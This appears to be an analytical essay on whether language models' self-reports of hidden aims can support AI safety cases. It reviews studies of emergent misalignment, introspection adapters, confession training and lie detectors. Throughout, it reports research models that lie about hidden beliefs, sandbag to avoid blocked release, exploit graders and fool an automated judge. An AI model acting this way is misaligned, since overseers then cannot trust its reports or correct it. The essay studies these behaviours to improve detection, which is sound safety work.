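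Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, ten times each, and scored the most harmful answer to each prompt. They also asked the model in four ways whether it was aligned or misaligned, for instance by having it choose a word or give a number. The table shows averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless or aligned) to 1.

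| Stage | Trivia: measured harm | Trivia: self-rating | Code: measured harm | Code: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | near 0 | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harm. But corrective training on trivia lowered the ratings much more than the harm. The full-size model recovered, with its harm score falling from 0.80 to 0.18, while the two smaller ones stayed more harmful than their ratings suggested. A developer who relied on the ratings to check whether the training had worked would have overestimated its success.

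Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad output. They showed each model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked 150 times which it resembled more. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 percent of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when sampled ten times per prompt, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the prompts respectively.

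The results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Weckauff and colleagues also collected graded self-ratings, and the three models that called themselves aligned scored between 0.28 and 0.41, up from 0.04 before training. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code scored 0.36, within the same range. A forced choice can hide a shift of this size, because a model that rates itself 0.36 is still nearer to the aligned description and may choose it every time.

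The form of the question doesn't explain everything, though. The models trained on legal and security advice were about as harmful as those that called themselves misaligned, but they still rated themselves as more aligned than misaligned, even on a graded scale. Vaugrante and colleagues mostly compared models with earlier versions of themselves, while Weckauff and colleagues compared models trained on different subjects. Self-ratings may therefore be better for detecting that a model has changed than for telling which of two models is more harmful. A developer using them would need to record ratings before and after training.

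The split also appeared when Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own answers beside a substitute and asked which it was more likely to have written. The model trained on financial advice recognised 99 percent of its most harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code recognised 97 percent of its harmless answers but only 14 percent of its most harmful ones, so it was describing a harmless assistant while giving harmful answers.

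Even when a model's self-reports match its behaviour, they may not involve access to its internal states. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training on bad advice makes a model play a malicious character, and that such a character would call itself misaligned without drawing on any internal state. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the activation patterns for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly unrelated within every model. This would fit the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett describe.

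### Introspection adapters

If models don't reliably volunteer what they have learned, a developer might train them to do so. Shenoy and colleagues built 682 models with known behaviours in eight categories, all from the same original model. They then used true descriptions of these behaviours to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of the models. With the adapter attached, a model had to describe its own behaviour in answer to general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. A further round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

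Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on the 56 AuditBench models, which it had not seen in training. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With the adapter, the investigator succeeded in 59 percent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their best tool, so the adapter's advantage may be very small.

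Other tests went further from the training examples:

- Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports, limited to five guesses, identified the missing refusals in 57.8 percent of attempts.
- One model had learned 52 ways of exploiting the flaws of an automated grader. With the adapter it admitted 16 of them, compared with two without it, but it never stated its underlying aim of pleasing the grader.
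- Two models had learned to sandbag in an earlier contest between research teams. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of their answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for models that did not sandbag.

Only the last result has a matching false-alarm rate, and at those rates a single report of sandbagging is weak evidence. If five of 100 models were sandbagging and all 100 were asked once, an auditor would expect about 1.7 true reports and 15 false ones. The auditor could ask each model hundreds of times and compare how often it reports sandbagging, but would need models known not to sandbag as a baseline.

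The main problem is that models with the adapter sometimes report behaviours they don't have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original model, which had not been trained to have any of the behaviours, many of its reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set. The ability to report behaviours also transfers poorly, at least in smaller models. An adapter for a model with 14 billion parameters reported 64.4 percent of new behaviours similar to those in its training, but only about 10 percent of those in AuditBench. Models trained to detect altered activations also did poorly on unfamiliar patterns.

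Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the method on eight other models of this smaller size, seven with a trained-in behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a hit if any of the five answers named the behaviour. The hit rate was 1.00 for a model that inserted French phrases into its answers and 0.00 for one that switched to French altogether. Over all eight models, 59 percent of answers named a wrong behaviour. When the adapter failed, the model still answered, and in the two worst cases at least 99 percent of the answers were confident but made up.

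Their own method trains a separate adapter for each model. It compares the model's activations on its training data with those on neutral text, and trains the adapter to keep the difference active while the model describes itself. This raised the average hit rate from 0.39 to 0.66 and lowered the share of invented behaviours to 29 percent. However, the auditor must have the model's training data, and could read that data instead.

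One of their experiments addresses this objection. They trained an adapter at five checkpoints during the training of the model that switches to French. The hit rate was at most 0.08 at the two checkpoints before the model had properly learned the habit, and above 0.50 at the three later ones. The adapter had the same training data each time, so the reports depended on what the model had learned and didn't merely repeat the data.

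### Admitting mistakes and confessing

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler training signal. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges, each containing the model's answer to a school-level question, followed by its truthful report of whether that answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong, and none of the examples involved a secret aim.

They tested the model on four long tasks. In a typical one, it had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. The secret aim was in the system prompt, along with an order to keep it confidential. In control runs there was no secret aim. The untrained model always denied having one. The trained model reached an F1 score of 0.98, a measure that combines the hit rate with the share of admissions that are true. For equal numbers of runs with and without a secret aim:

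F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F)

The hit rate was about 96 or 97 percent, and false alarms occurred in 0 to 1 percent of control runs. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the aim's details, depending on the task.

This is the best result of any of these methods, but it came from the easiest test. The secret aim was written in the conversation, where the model could reread it, so admitting it required no knowledge of anything learned in training. Li and colleagues warn that the method may not work for aims that a model acquires in training and can't put into words. Confessing also meant disobeying the order to keep quiet, and the trained model had become somewhat less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, it followed the system prompt 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent.

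OpenAI's method also rewards honest reports about the model's own conduct. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-5 to write a "confession" after finishing a task. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model wrote one on a quarter of the training tasks, stating whether it had complied with OpenAI's policy. In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. If a model cheats and then admits it, it keeps the reward for the task and earns another for the admission.

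An automated judge decides whether a confession is honest, and a model could learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues reply that the truth is usually easier to prove. If the judge accepts false denials half the time and true admissions more often, the model gets more reward on average by admitting. They tested this on tasks that required sentences of exact lengths, using a judge that counted words badly. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet the accuracy of confessions about these failures rose to nearly 100 percent.

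That argument works well for word counts, because anyone can check an admission. It is less convincing for a hidden aim that leaves no trace in the answer, since the judge would have little basis for preferring an admission to a denial.

Barak and colleagues also tried the method on kinds of misbehaviour outside its training. Training mainly increased the share of misbehaviour that the model admitted. It made little difference in runs without misbehaviour, where even the untrained model seldom confessed to anything. On a test of sandbagging, confessions seemed to get worse. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below a score that would have blocked its release. Similarly, the model that exploited its grader reported many of its habits but not the aim behind them. In a safety argument the aim often matters more than the habits,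 because it may lead to actions nobody has tested for.

### Honesty as a separate condition

All these experiments measure how often a model reports something true about itself. When a model fails to report a fact, as with a missed injection, it may not have registered the fact, or it may have registered it and not reported it. Honesty distinguishes between these cases, unlike accuracy, self-rated ability and awareness, because it concerns whether a model withholds or misstates what it has registered.

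If a model never makes a true report by luck, then:

hit rate = chance that the model has registered the state × chance that it says so

A model that registers a tendency 90 percent of the time and reports it in half of those cases has a hit rate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A model that registers the tendency only half the time but reports it in 90 percent of those cases has the same hit rate. Perfect honesty would raise the first model's hit rate to 0.9, but the second's only to 0.5, because it fails to register the tendency half the time.

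Real models are also sometimes right by chance. Suppose the adapter makes a model claim sandbagging 15.8 percent of the time even when it has registered nothing. The sandbagging models' 33.0 percent hit rate could then come from models that always registered the behaviour and reported it a third of the time, or from models that registered it in about a fifth of their answers and reported it every time, with chance claims making up the rest. The hit rate alone can't show which is true.

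Other evidence can sometimes show whether a model that denies a behaviour is unaware of it or hiding it. The AuditBench models often confessed before they were trained not to, which suggests that many of them knew about their behaviour and learned to hide it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that new models trained on the ordinary answers of such secretive models confessed more often than the originals, so the knowledge transferred more readily than the secrecy.

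Cooney and colleagues showed the separation by training 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. One believes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that it should use feminine endings, and does so. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny it, then tells the user it doesn't have that information. Anyone who read only the answer might conclude that the model had no access to its belief.

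Even an honest model can fail to report something it isn't aware of, and honesty training can't fix that. Cooney and colleagues think it likely that a model could have a misaligned goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model had broken a rule out of confusion than when it had done so on purpose.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues distinguishes honest reports from correct ones. They collected hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, which it presumably believed. Training the model to correctly call these answers false mostly removed the improvement in admitting secret aims. Training it to call them true, in line with its beliefs, restored much of the improvement. The model apparently learned to say what it believed, whether or not the belief was correct.

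### When a model has something to hide

Whether a model admits a tendency may depend on what the tendency is. For example, a model might have 100 tendencies, 90 of them harmless and ten that would lead its developer to retrain it. If it registers each with a probability of 0.9, admits every harmless one it registers and never admits the others, its overall hit rate is 81 percent, but its hit rate for the ten that matter is zero. A test on harmless habits, such as inserting French phrases, would not show whether the model admits those ten.

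Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated their harmful behaviour on a test of misuse under pressure, predicting rates that were on average 42 percentage points too low. To check whether the models were concealing this behaviour, the researchers used a list experiment, a method for sensitive questions in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Models revealed no more about themselves this way than when asked directly. Their predictions improved when they had to choose which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour, but they may have drawn on general knowledge of AI systems. The evidence fits a lack of self-knowledge at least as well as it fits concealment.

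A confidence rating is also a self-report, so asking for one doesn't settle whether a model is being honest. A model that falsely denies having an aim can add that it is 95 percent sure, just as it would if the denial were true. A model can therefore score very well on awareness when tested on reports it has no reason to falsify, and still lie about its aims without its confidence ratings revealing it.

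Measurements that bypass the model's statements may help, but they are not yet reliable. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors and scored each by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, so guessing scores 0.5. One detector used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked unrelated follow-up questions. It scored 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 0.50 on models trained to hide something. Two detectors based on activations fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and from 0.81 to 0.65. On the trained models, only an AI judge that read their written reasoning did well, scoring 0.82. But the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief, which made the judge's task easier than it would be with a model that hid its reasoning too.

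### How to test whether honesty training works

A defender of self-reports can reply that developers can train a model to be more honest. After training on a few hundred examples of admitted mistakes, GPT-4.1 revealed aims it had been told to hide. Confession training needs no examples of known misbehaviour, so a developer can include it in all of a model's training tasks. This makes the model less likely to learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting in a separate adapter that is switched off during normal work, so the training can't affect the model's ordinary behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that this method detected 96 percent of cases in one auditing test.

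These results make the reply plausible when a prompt or a short course of training has produced the concealment. They don't show whether it holds for a capable model that has acquired its own aim and benefits from hiding it, because researchers have no confirmed example of such a model to test.

Cooney and colleagues propose a contest between two teams as a substitute. A red team builds models, some of which lie about a hidden belief, and may train them to evade detection. A blue team tries to identify the lies without too many false alarms. The red team has to show that its models hold the beliefs they deny. This makes the test partly circular, because proving that a model believes something it denies is itself a way of detecting the lie, so the contest can include only lies that someone can detect. A model might also recognise the contest and lie less skilfully there than in ordinary use.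 And the red team will usually have far less computing power than the company that trained the model, so its lying models may be easier to catch than models that lie outside the contest.

Under the two-factor formula, such a contest should measure separately how often the model has registered a hidden belief and how often it admits the beliefs it has registered. Before asking for any confession, the red team could estimate the first with tasks that require the belief without mentioning it, such as the French translation. In Cooney and colleagues' most successful version of the gender test, the trained belief showed in 78 percent of such tasks. The blue team would then apply its honesty training and count how many of the registered beliefs the model admits, counting harmless and damaging ones separately. It would also need to ask about things the model does not hide, such as whether it knows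 the user's age, to find out how often the training produces false confessions. If admissions rose for harmless beliefs but not for damaging ones, the training would have failed where a developer needs it most, even if the overall hit rate had improved.

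## Which dimension each use of self-reports in a safety case depends on

Suppose a developer asks a new model whether it has any aims the developer did not intend, and the model says no. The developer could cite this answer in a safety case, but on its own it doesn't establish that the model has no hidden aim. The developer also needs an argument connecting the answer to that claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without such an argument. For a self-report, the argument concerns how the model would have answered if it did have a hidden aim.

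That argument depends on what the developer wants to infer. Four uses need different premises:

| Use | What the developer infers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | It reports no hidden aim, so it probably has none | Models with such an aim usually report it |
| Alarm | It reports a hidden aim, so someone should investigate | Models without such an aim rarely report one, and some with it do |
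| Sorting | It is sure of these reports, so people need to check only the others | Confidence is higher for right reports than for wrong ones |
| Vouching | It says it knows itself well, so its reports are believable | Models that claim more self-knowledge have more |

Reassurance and alarms depend on different parts of accuracy. Sorting depends on awareness, and vouching depends on self-rated ability. All four also require some honesty, though alarms require the least.

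### Reassurance needs a high hit rate

The argument for reassurance has three premises:

- If the model had a hidden aim, it would probably have registered it.
- If it had registered the aim, it would probably say so when asked.
- The developer asked, and the model reported no hidden aim.

The whole inference depends on the hit rate, which is the chance that a model registers its hidden aim multiplied by the chance that it then admits it. For example, if 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, the developer puts the probability for any one of them at 10 percent before asking. This example assumes the 20 percent hit rate and zero false-alarm rate that Lindsey found for injected concepts. These rates don't come from hidden aims, so the results only illustrate the reasoning.

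Of the 100 models with a hidden aim, 20 report it and 80 answer that they have none. The other 900 truthfully give the same answer as those 80. Of the 980 models that answer "no", 80 therefore have a hidden aim, so a "no" lowers the probability that a model has one from 10 percent to 8.2 percent.

In general, if p is the probability before asking, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

probability after "no" = p(1 − H) / (p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

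With p at 10 percent and no false alarms, the formula gives:

| Hit rate | Probability of a hidden aim after "no" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 91% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

To bring the probability down to 1 percent, the developer needs a hit rate of about 91 percent. Even if models reported every planted aim in a test, the test would need 32 such aims for the developer to be 95 percent confident that the hit rate was above 91 percent. The AuditBench collection has 56 models but only 14 different hidden behaviours.

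An overall accuracy score would hide the problem. In the example, 920 of the 1,000 models (92 percent) answer correctly. If every model said no, 90 percent would still answer correctly, even though the answers would provide no information.

Better self-knowledge doesn't guarantee a higher hit rate. Lindsey suggests that introspective awareness might make more advanced deception possible. If an old model registered its aims 50 percent of the time and reported 90 percent of those it registered, its hit rate would be 45 percent. A new model that registered its aims 90 percent of the time but reported only 40 percent of those would have a hit rate of 36 percent.

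### Repeated questions and shared causes of error

A developer might try to make up for a low hit rate by asking many times. If each question had an independent 20 percent chance of revealing a hidden aim, a model with such an aim would answer no ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11 percent. Ten denials would then lower the probability of a hidden aim from 10 percent to 1.2 percent.

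But a model's answers are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes it miss or hide its aim once will probably do so again. Suppose that half of the 100 models with hidden aims never report them, and the other half report them 40 percent of the time. The hit rate for a single question is still 20 percent. After ten questions, all 50 of the silent models remain undetected, along with, on average, fewer than one of the others. The probability that a model has a hidden aim after saying no ten times is then 5.3 percent, and asking a thousand more times would hardly change it. If 80 of the 100 never report their aims and 20 always do, the probability stays at 8.2 percent however often the developer asks.

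Experiments give reasons to expect a model's misses to share causes. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 missed some injected concepts even at the same strengths where it noticed others, so its misses depended partly on the concept. The model that switched to French never named its habit in the 500 answers that Kutsyk and Zieliński collected. Someone who treated these answers as 500 independent pieces of evidence would have been almost certain that the habit didn't exist.

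Dishonesty can have the same effect, because a model that has learned to deny an aim can deny it under every wording of the question. A developer who plans to ask ten questions should therefore measure how many planted aims the model reports after ten questions, rather than calculate this from the hit rate for one question.

Asking repeatedly also produces more false alarms. If a model without a hidden aim has a 3 percent chance of wrongly reporting one each time it is asked, and these errors are independent, it has a 26 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten questions.

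### Alarms need few false alarms and some hits

When a model does report a hidden aim, the false-alarm rate matters most:

probability after "yes" = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

A "yes" would be conclusive only if there were no false alarms, and Lindsey's zero false alarms in 100 sham runs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. If 100 of 1,000 models had hidden aims, a hit rate of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 3 percent would produce a "yes" from 20 of those 100 and from 27 of the other 900. A "yes" would then raise the probability that a model has a hidden aim from 10 to 43 percent.

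Such an alarm would justify an investigation. If the developer investigated all 47 models that raised one, they would find 20 hidden aims, compared with about five if they picked 47 models at random. But if only 1 percent of models had a hidden aim, a "yes" would raise the probability that a model had one to just 6 percent.

For a "yes" to be nearly conclusive, raising the probability from 10 to 90 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.25 percent. To confirm a rate that low, a developer would need many more sham runs, about 1,200 with no false alarms.

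The wording of a question can make it better for one use and worse for another. When Lindsey asked the vaguer question of whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 42 percent of runs with an injection and 20 percent of runs without one. At these rates, a "yes" raises the probability of an injection from 10 percent to only 19 percent, while a "no" lowers it to 7.5 percent. Compared with the same answers to the direct question, a "no" is slightly stronger evidence against an injection, but a "yes" is much weaker evidence for one.

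Self-reports can serve as an alarm even if models are less honest than they would need to be for reassurance. A model that hides its aims lowers the hit rate, but its silence doesn't make another model's admission less credible. A model with a hidden aim also has an obvious reason to deny it, while a model without one usually has little reason to confess. But if a developer rewards confessions in training, a model may learn to confess to things it hasn't done, so the developer has to measure false alarms again afterwards.

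When self-reports serve as an alarm, silence is only weak evidence of safety. A developer who argues that the alarm would have gone off if something were wrong is using the self-reports for reassurance, and a hit rate of 20 percent is far too low for that.

### Sorting needs awareness

A developer may have thousands of self-reports and too few people to check them. If the model is more confident when it is right, the developer can accept its confident reports and check the doubtful ones. Take two models that each give 1,000 reports, 700 of them right, and are confident about 600:

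| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Confident reports that are right | 420 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Doubtful reports that are right | 280 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| Errors that checkers find among the doubtful reports | 120 | 240 |
| Errors that the developer accepts unchecked | 180 | 60 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The models are equally accurate and equally confident on average, so neither accuracy nor self-rated ability distinguishes them. Model C's confidence gives no information about which of its reports are wrong, so checking its doubtful reports finds no more errors than checking 400 at random. People would have to check 800 of its reports to find 240 errors. To sort reports for checking, the developer needs resolution rather than calibration, because the doubtful reports must be wrong more often than the others.

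Whether sorting saves work also depends on how harmful an error is. Checking a group of reports is worthwhile if the share of errors multiplied by the harm of an undetected error exceeds the work of a check. Suppose an undetected error is as bad as having to do five checks. With Model D, the best policy is to check the 400 doubtful reports and accept 60 errors, which together are as bad as doing 700 checks. With Model C, the best policy is to check all 1,000 reports.

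One in ten of Model D's confident reports is wrong, so they are worth checking too once missing an error would be worse than doing ten checks. Awareness then saves no work if the developer can check every report. Missing a hidden aim would be far worse than doing ten checks, so for the most serious questions, confidence is mainly useful for deciding what to check first when people can't check everything.

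Sorting is also vulnerable to a dishonest model. Suppose ten of Model D's 60 confident errors are false denials of a hidden aim. These reports would never reach a checker, and Model D would still have an AUROC of 0.79. A developer can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of confident reports and every report about aims, whatever its confidence.

This use has little basis so far. Ferrara tested eight models, and only one clearly showed any awareness in reports about its own computation. That model's confidence only weakly indicated whether its reports were correct.

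### Vouching needs evidence that self-ratings track accuracy

Suppose the model with a hit rate of 20 percent estimates that it would notice and report a hidden aim 95 percent of the time. A developer who believed this would conclude from a "no" answer that the probability of a hidden aim had fallen from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. With the actual hit rate, it falls only to 8.2 percent.

The claim "I know myself well" is a self-report, so using it to support other self-reports is circular. A model that is wrong about its aims may also be wrong about how well it knows them. A dishonest model would have a strong incentive to claim excellent self-knowledge, because that claim would make its denials more convincing.

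Using a model's claims of self-knowledge to justify trusting its self-reports is circular unless the developer shows that models that claim more self-knowledge have more of it. No published study seems to have shown this for introspection.

Reviewers of safety arguments already apply this standard to people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the automation of AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) refers to earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys of the kind Anthropic used. A model's estimate of its own abilities deserves at least as much scrutiny.

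Even if a model's estimates of its own accuracy correlated well with its measured accuracy, they could help only with kinds of report that nobody has tested, and only if the correlation held for those as well. A developer who has measured the accuracy of a kind of report doesn't need the model's estimate of it.

### Why ask a model when the developer can check?

Measuring hit rates, false-alarm rates or awareness requires many cases where the truth is already known. A critic could object that someone who can find out whether a model has a hidden aim doesn't need to ask it. Ferrara makes the related argument that overseers who read activations at least have a signal to work with, since his probes detected alterations that the models didn't report.

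However, the developer can assess a model without already knowing its aims. They can measure a hit rate on models in which they have planted an aim, and then question the new model. Doctors do much the same when they compare a cheap test with an expensive one on some patients and then use the cheap test on others.

Self-reports can also cover more topics than a probe, which detects only what someone trained it to detect. A general question may bring out something nobody thought to look for, as when the model that exploited its grader reported 16 of its 52 tricks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, treats models' interpretation of themselves as one of six research orientations and separately discusses how to validate their reports.

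The critic is right about anything a developer can easily check directly. Giving a model an exam is a better way to learn whether it can pass than asking it. The critic is also right about reports that add nothing to what an outsider could see. One of Ferrara's controls compares a model's report with the answer of a copy that sees only the visible output. If an outside observer does as well from that output alone, the developer can use the observer, which has less reason to conceal the model's aims.

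The value of self-reports ultimately depends on how many hidden aims they would reveal that other methods miss. Suppose tests of behaviour find 80 percent of hidden aims and self-reports find 20 percent. If self-reports reveal only aims that the tests also find, the combined hit rate stays at 80 percent. If the two methods miss cases independently, it rises to 84 percent, and if self-reports reveal exactly the aims that the tests miss, it reaches 100 percent. An aim that a model hides in both its actions and its words would escape both methods, so the developer needs to measure the overlap on planted cases.

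### From planted cases to natural ones

A more serious objection is that rates measured on planted cases may not hold for aims that arise by themselves in training. Lindsey has the same doubt about his own results. Opus 4.1 hardly ever recognised an injection unless the prompt had explained what might happen, and a developer looking for an aim that arose by itself can't tell the model what to look for.

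Planted aims also differ from natural ones in how they develop. Researchers usually add a planted aim in a short course of training on one kind of example, whereas a natural aim could develop over months of training on many tasks. The longer training might make a natural aim easier to report. In the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, further training on choices alone made a model's reports of its preferences much more accurate. But longer training might also reward the model for hiding the aim, so nobody can say in advance whether the hit rate would be higher or lower for natural aims than for planted ones.

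The available evidence on transfer is not encouraging. An introspection adapter for a smaller model missed most of the planted behaviours that were unlike its training examples, and a natural aim could differ from those examples even more.

A lower hit rate would damage reassurance much more than alarms. Suppose a developer measures a hit rate of 95 percent on planted aims and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, but the hit rate for natural aims is only 50 percent:

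| | If the hit rate is 95%, as measured | If it is really 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hidden aim after "no" | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Probability of a hidden aim after "yes" | 78% | 65% |

A developer who trusted the planted cases would underestimate the danger after a "no" by a factor of nine. After a "yes", they would investigate either way.

Alarms are more sensitive to changes in the false-alarm rate, which may not transfer either. For Gemma 3 27B, changing the image and rewording the prompt raised false alarms from almost none to a great many. But false alarms are easier to study in realistic conditions than hits, because developers have many ordinary conversations in which nobody has altered anything.

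Another danger is that if a developer trains a model to confess and then tests it with similar questions, the hit rate may rise on the test and nowhere else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

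Anthropic takes precautions against this in its tests of behaviour. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it says that many of its test scenarios are new for each run and that it did not train the model on any of them. Tests of self-reports need the same precautions. A developer could also leave whole categories of hidden behaviour out of training and publish the hit rate for the worst category as well as the average.

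Real incidents can partly replace planted cases. If monitoring shows that a model cheated on a task, the developer can ask the model about it and compare the answer with the log. But these incidents include only misbehaviour that the monitoring caught. A model may admit visible cheating more readily than misbehaviour it has concealed, so the measured hit rate could still be too high.

### Self-reports in published safety arguments

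The safety arguments that developers publish give self-reports little weight. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a common standard for reports under laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. They divide the risk of AI misbehaviour into means, motive and opportunity. Their main indicators of motive are:

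- "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave
- incidents of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored
- results from studies of the model's internal workings
- logs of misbehaviour

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. It does not present a model's self-reports about its motives as a separate method, although an auditor may well question a model about its aims, and OpenAI has trained a model to write confessions.

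Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous, consistently pursued hidden goal comes closer to using self-reports. It has three main claims: Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce such goals, its tests found no evidence of any, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic doesn't consider any of these claims sufficient alone. The test findings it reproduces are mostly about what the model did, and none is a statement by the model about its own aims.

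Self-reports by other models do support the claim about training. Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and those that learned to lie about certain information readily admitted it when pressed. A model with a planted objective stopped confessing only after intensive further training. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that small changes to its normal training wouldn't produce a subtly misaligned model.

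These confessions help support a premise that reassurance depends on, which is that a model with a hidden aim would say so. But the aims were planted, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the models were less capable than Opus 4.6. Ordinary training might also accidentally teach a model to hide its aims, for example if graders consistently preferred answers in which it denied having unwelcome ones.

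Anthropic also considers a model that behaves well for many months after its release because it has decided it can't risk getting caught. It accepts that good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of alignment in such a case, but thinks it very unlikely that current models would reach this point without earlier warning failures. This is the same problem as misses with a shared cause, but in actions instead of answers, since thousands of uneventful conversations would add little evidence if the same strategy explained them all.

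The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer has a larger role. Anthropic reports that none of the misbehaviour it knew of in Opus 4.6 involved an apparent attempt to hide what was happening from a monitor that could read this reasoning. Such reasoning isn't a self-report in the usual sense, because it doesn't answer a question about the model. But it is still used for reassurance when someone concludes from its innocent content that the model has no hidden goal, and that conclusion depends on how often a hidden goal would appear in the text. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, therefore counts the model's capacity for opaque reasoning and for keeping secrets as relevant evidence.

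In one case, Anthropic used a model's judgement without using a self-report. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 the code for each of Opus 4.6's training environments and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each was to encourage power-seeking. Apart from a few environments where the grading failed, no score exceeded 18. This result depends on Opus 4.5's honesty, because a misaligned model might try to protect a successor with similar aims. It doesn't depend on the model's ability to introspect, because Opus 4.5 was assessing code that people can read for themselves.

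Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training and an assessment of the models' alignment. None of the eight claims, as Anthropic states them, is about what a model says about itself.

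The same document contains a section entitled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The value of such a review depends on its content. If a model endorses the assessment of its own risk, it offers reassurance that a model with a hidden aim would have good reason to give. If it points out an error or an overlooked danger, people can check the point without trusting the model's motives or self-knowledge.

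According to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents that happened outside the tests.

METR reviewed the August argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on a model's self-reports, but it gets weaker as models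 improve.

METR's other work also relies mostly on external evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 using the report itself, the model's published documentation, outside research, METR's own capability tests and unpublished material from Anthropic. In its June 2026 progress report, METR rated incidents by how deceptive an AI agent had been and how far it had knowingly exceeded the user's boundaries. Judging what an agent knew may require reading its reasoning or asking it. A self-report would then help people interpret an incident they had already discovered, and an admission would be more informative than a denial.

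None of these organisations lists a model's confidence in its self-reports, or its claims to know itself well, as a kind of evidence. This caution is reasonable, and so is the small weight they give to denials. But they could make more use of alarms, which take little effort to collect and can be useful even with a modest hit rate. A developer could ask the same questions of a new model, models with planted aims and models without them, then publish all the answers and every wording it tried. An outside evaluator could then repeat the questions on models in which it had planted aims the developer had not seen.
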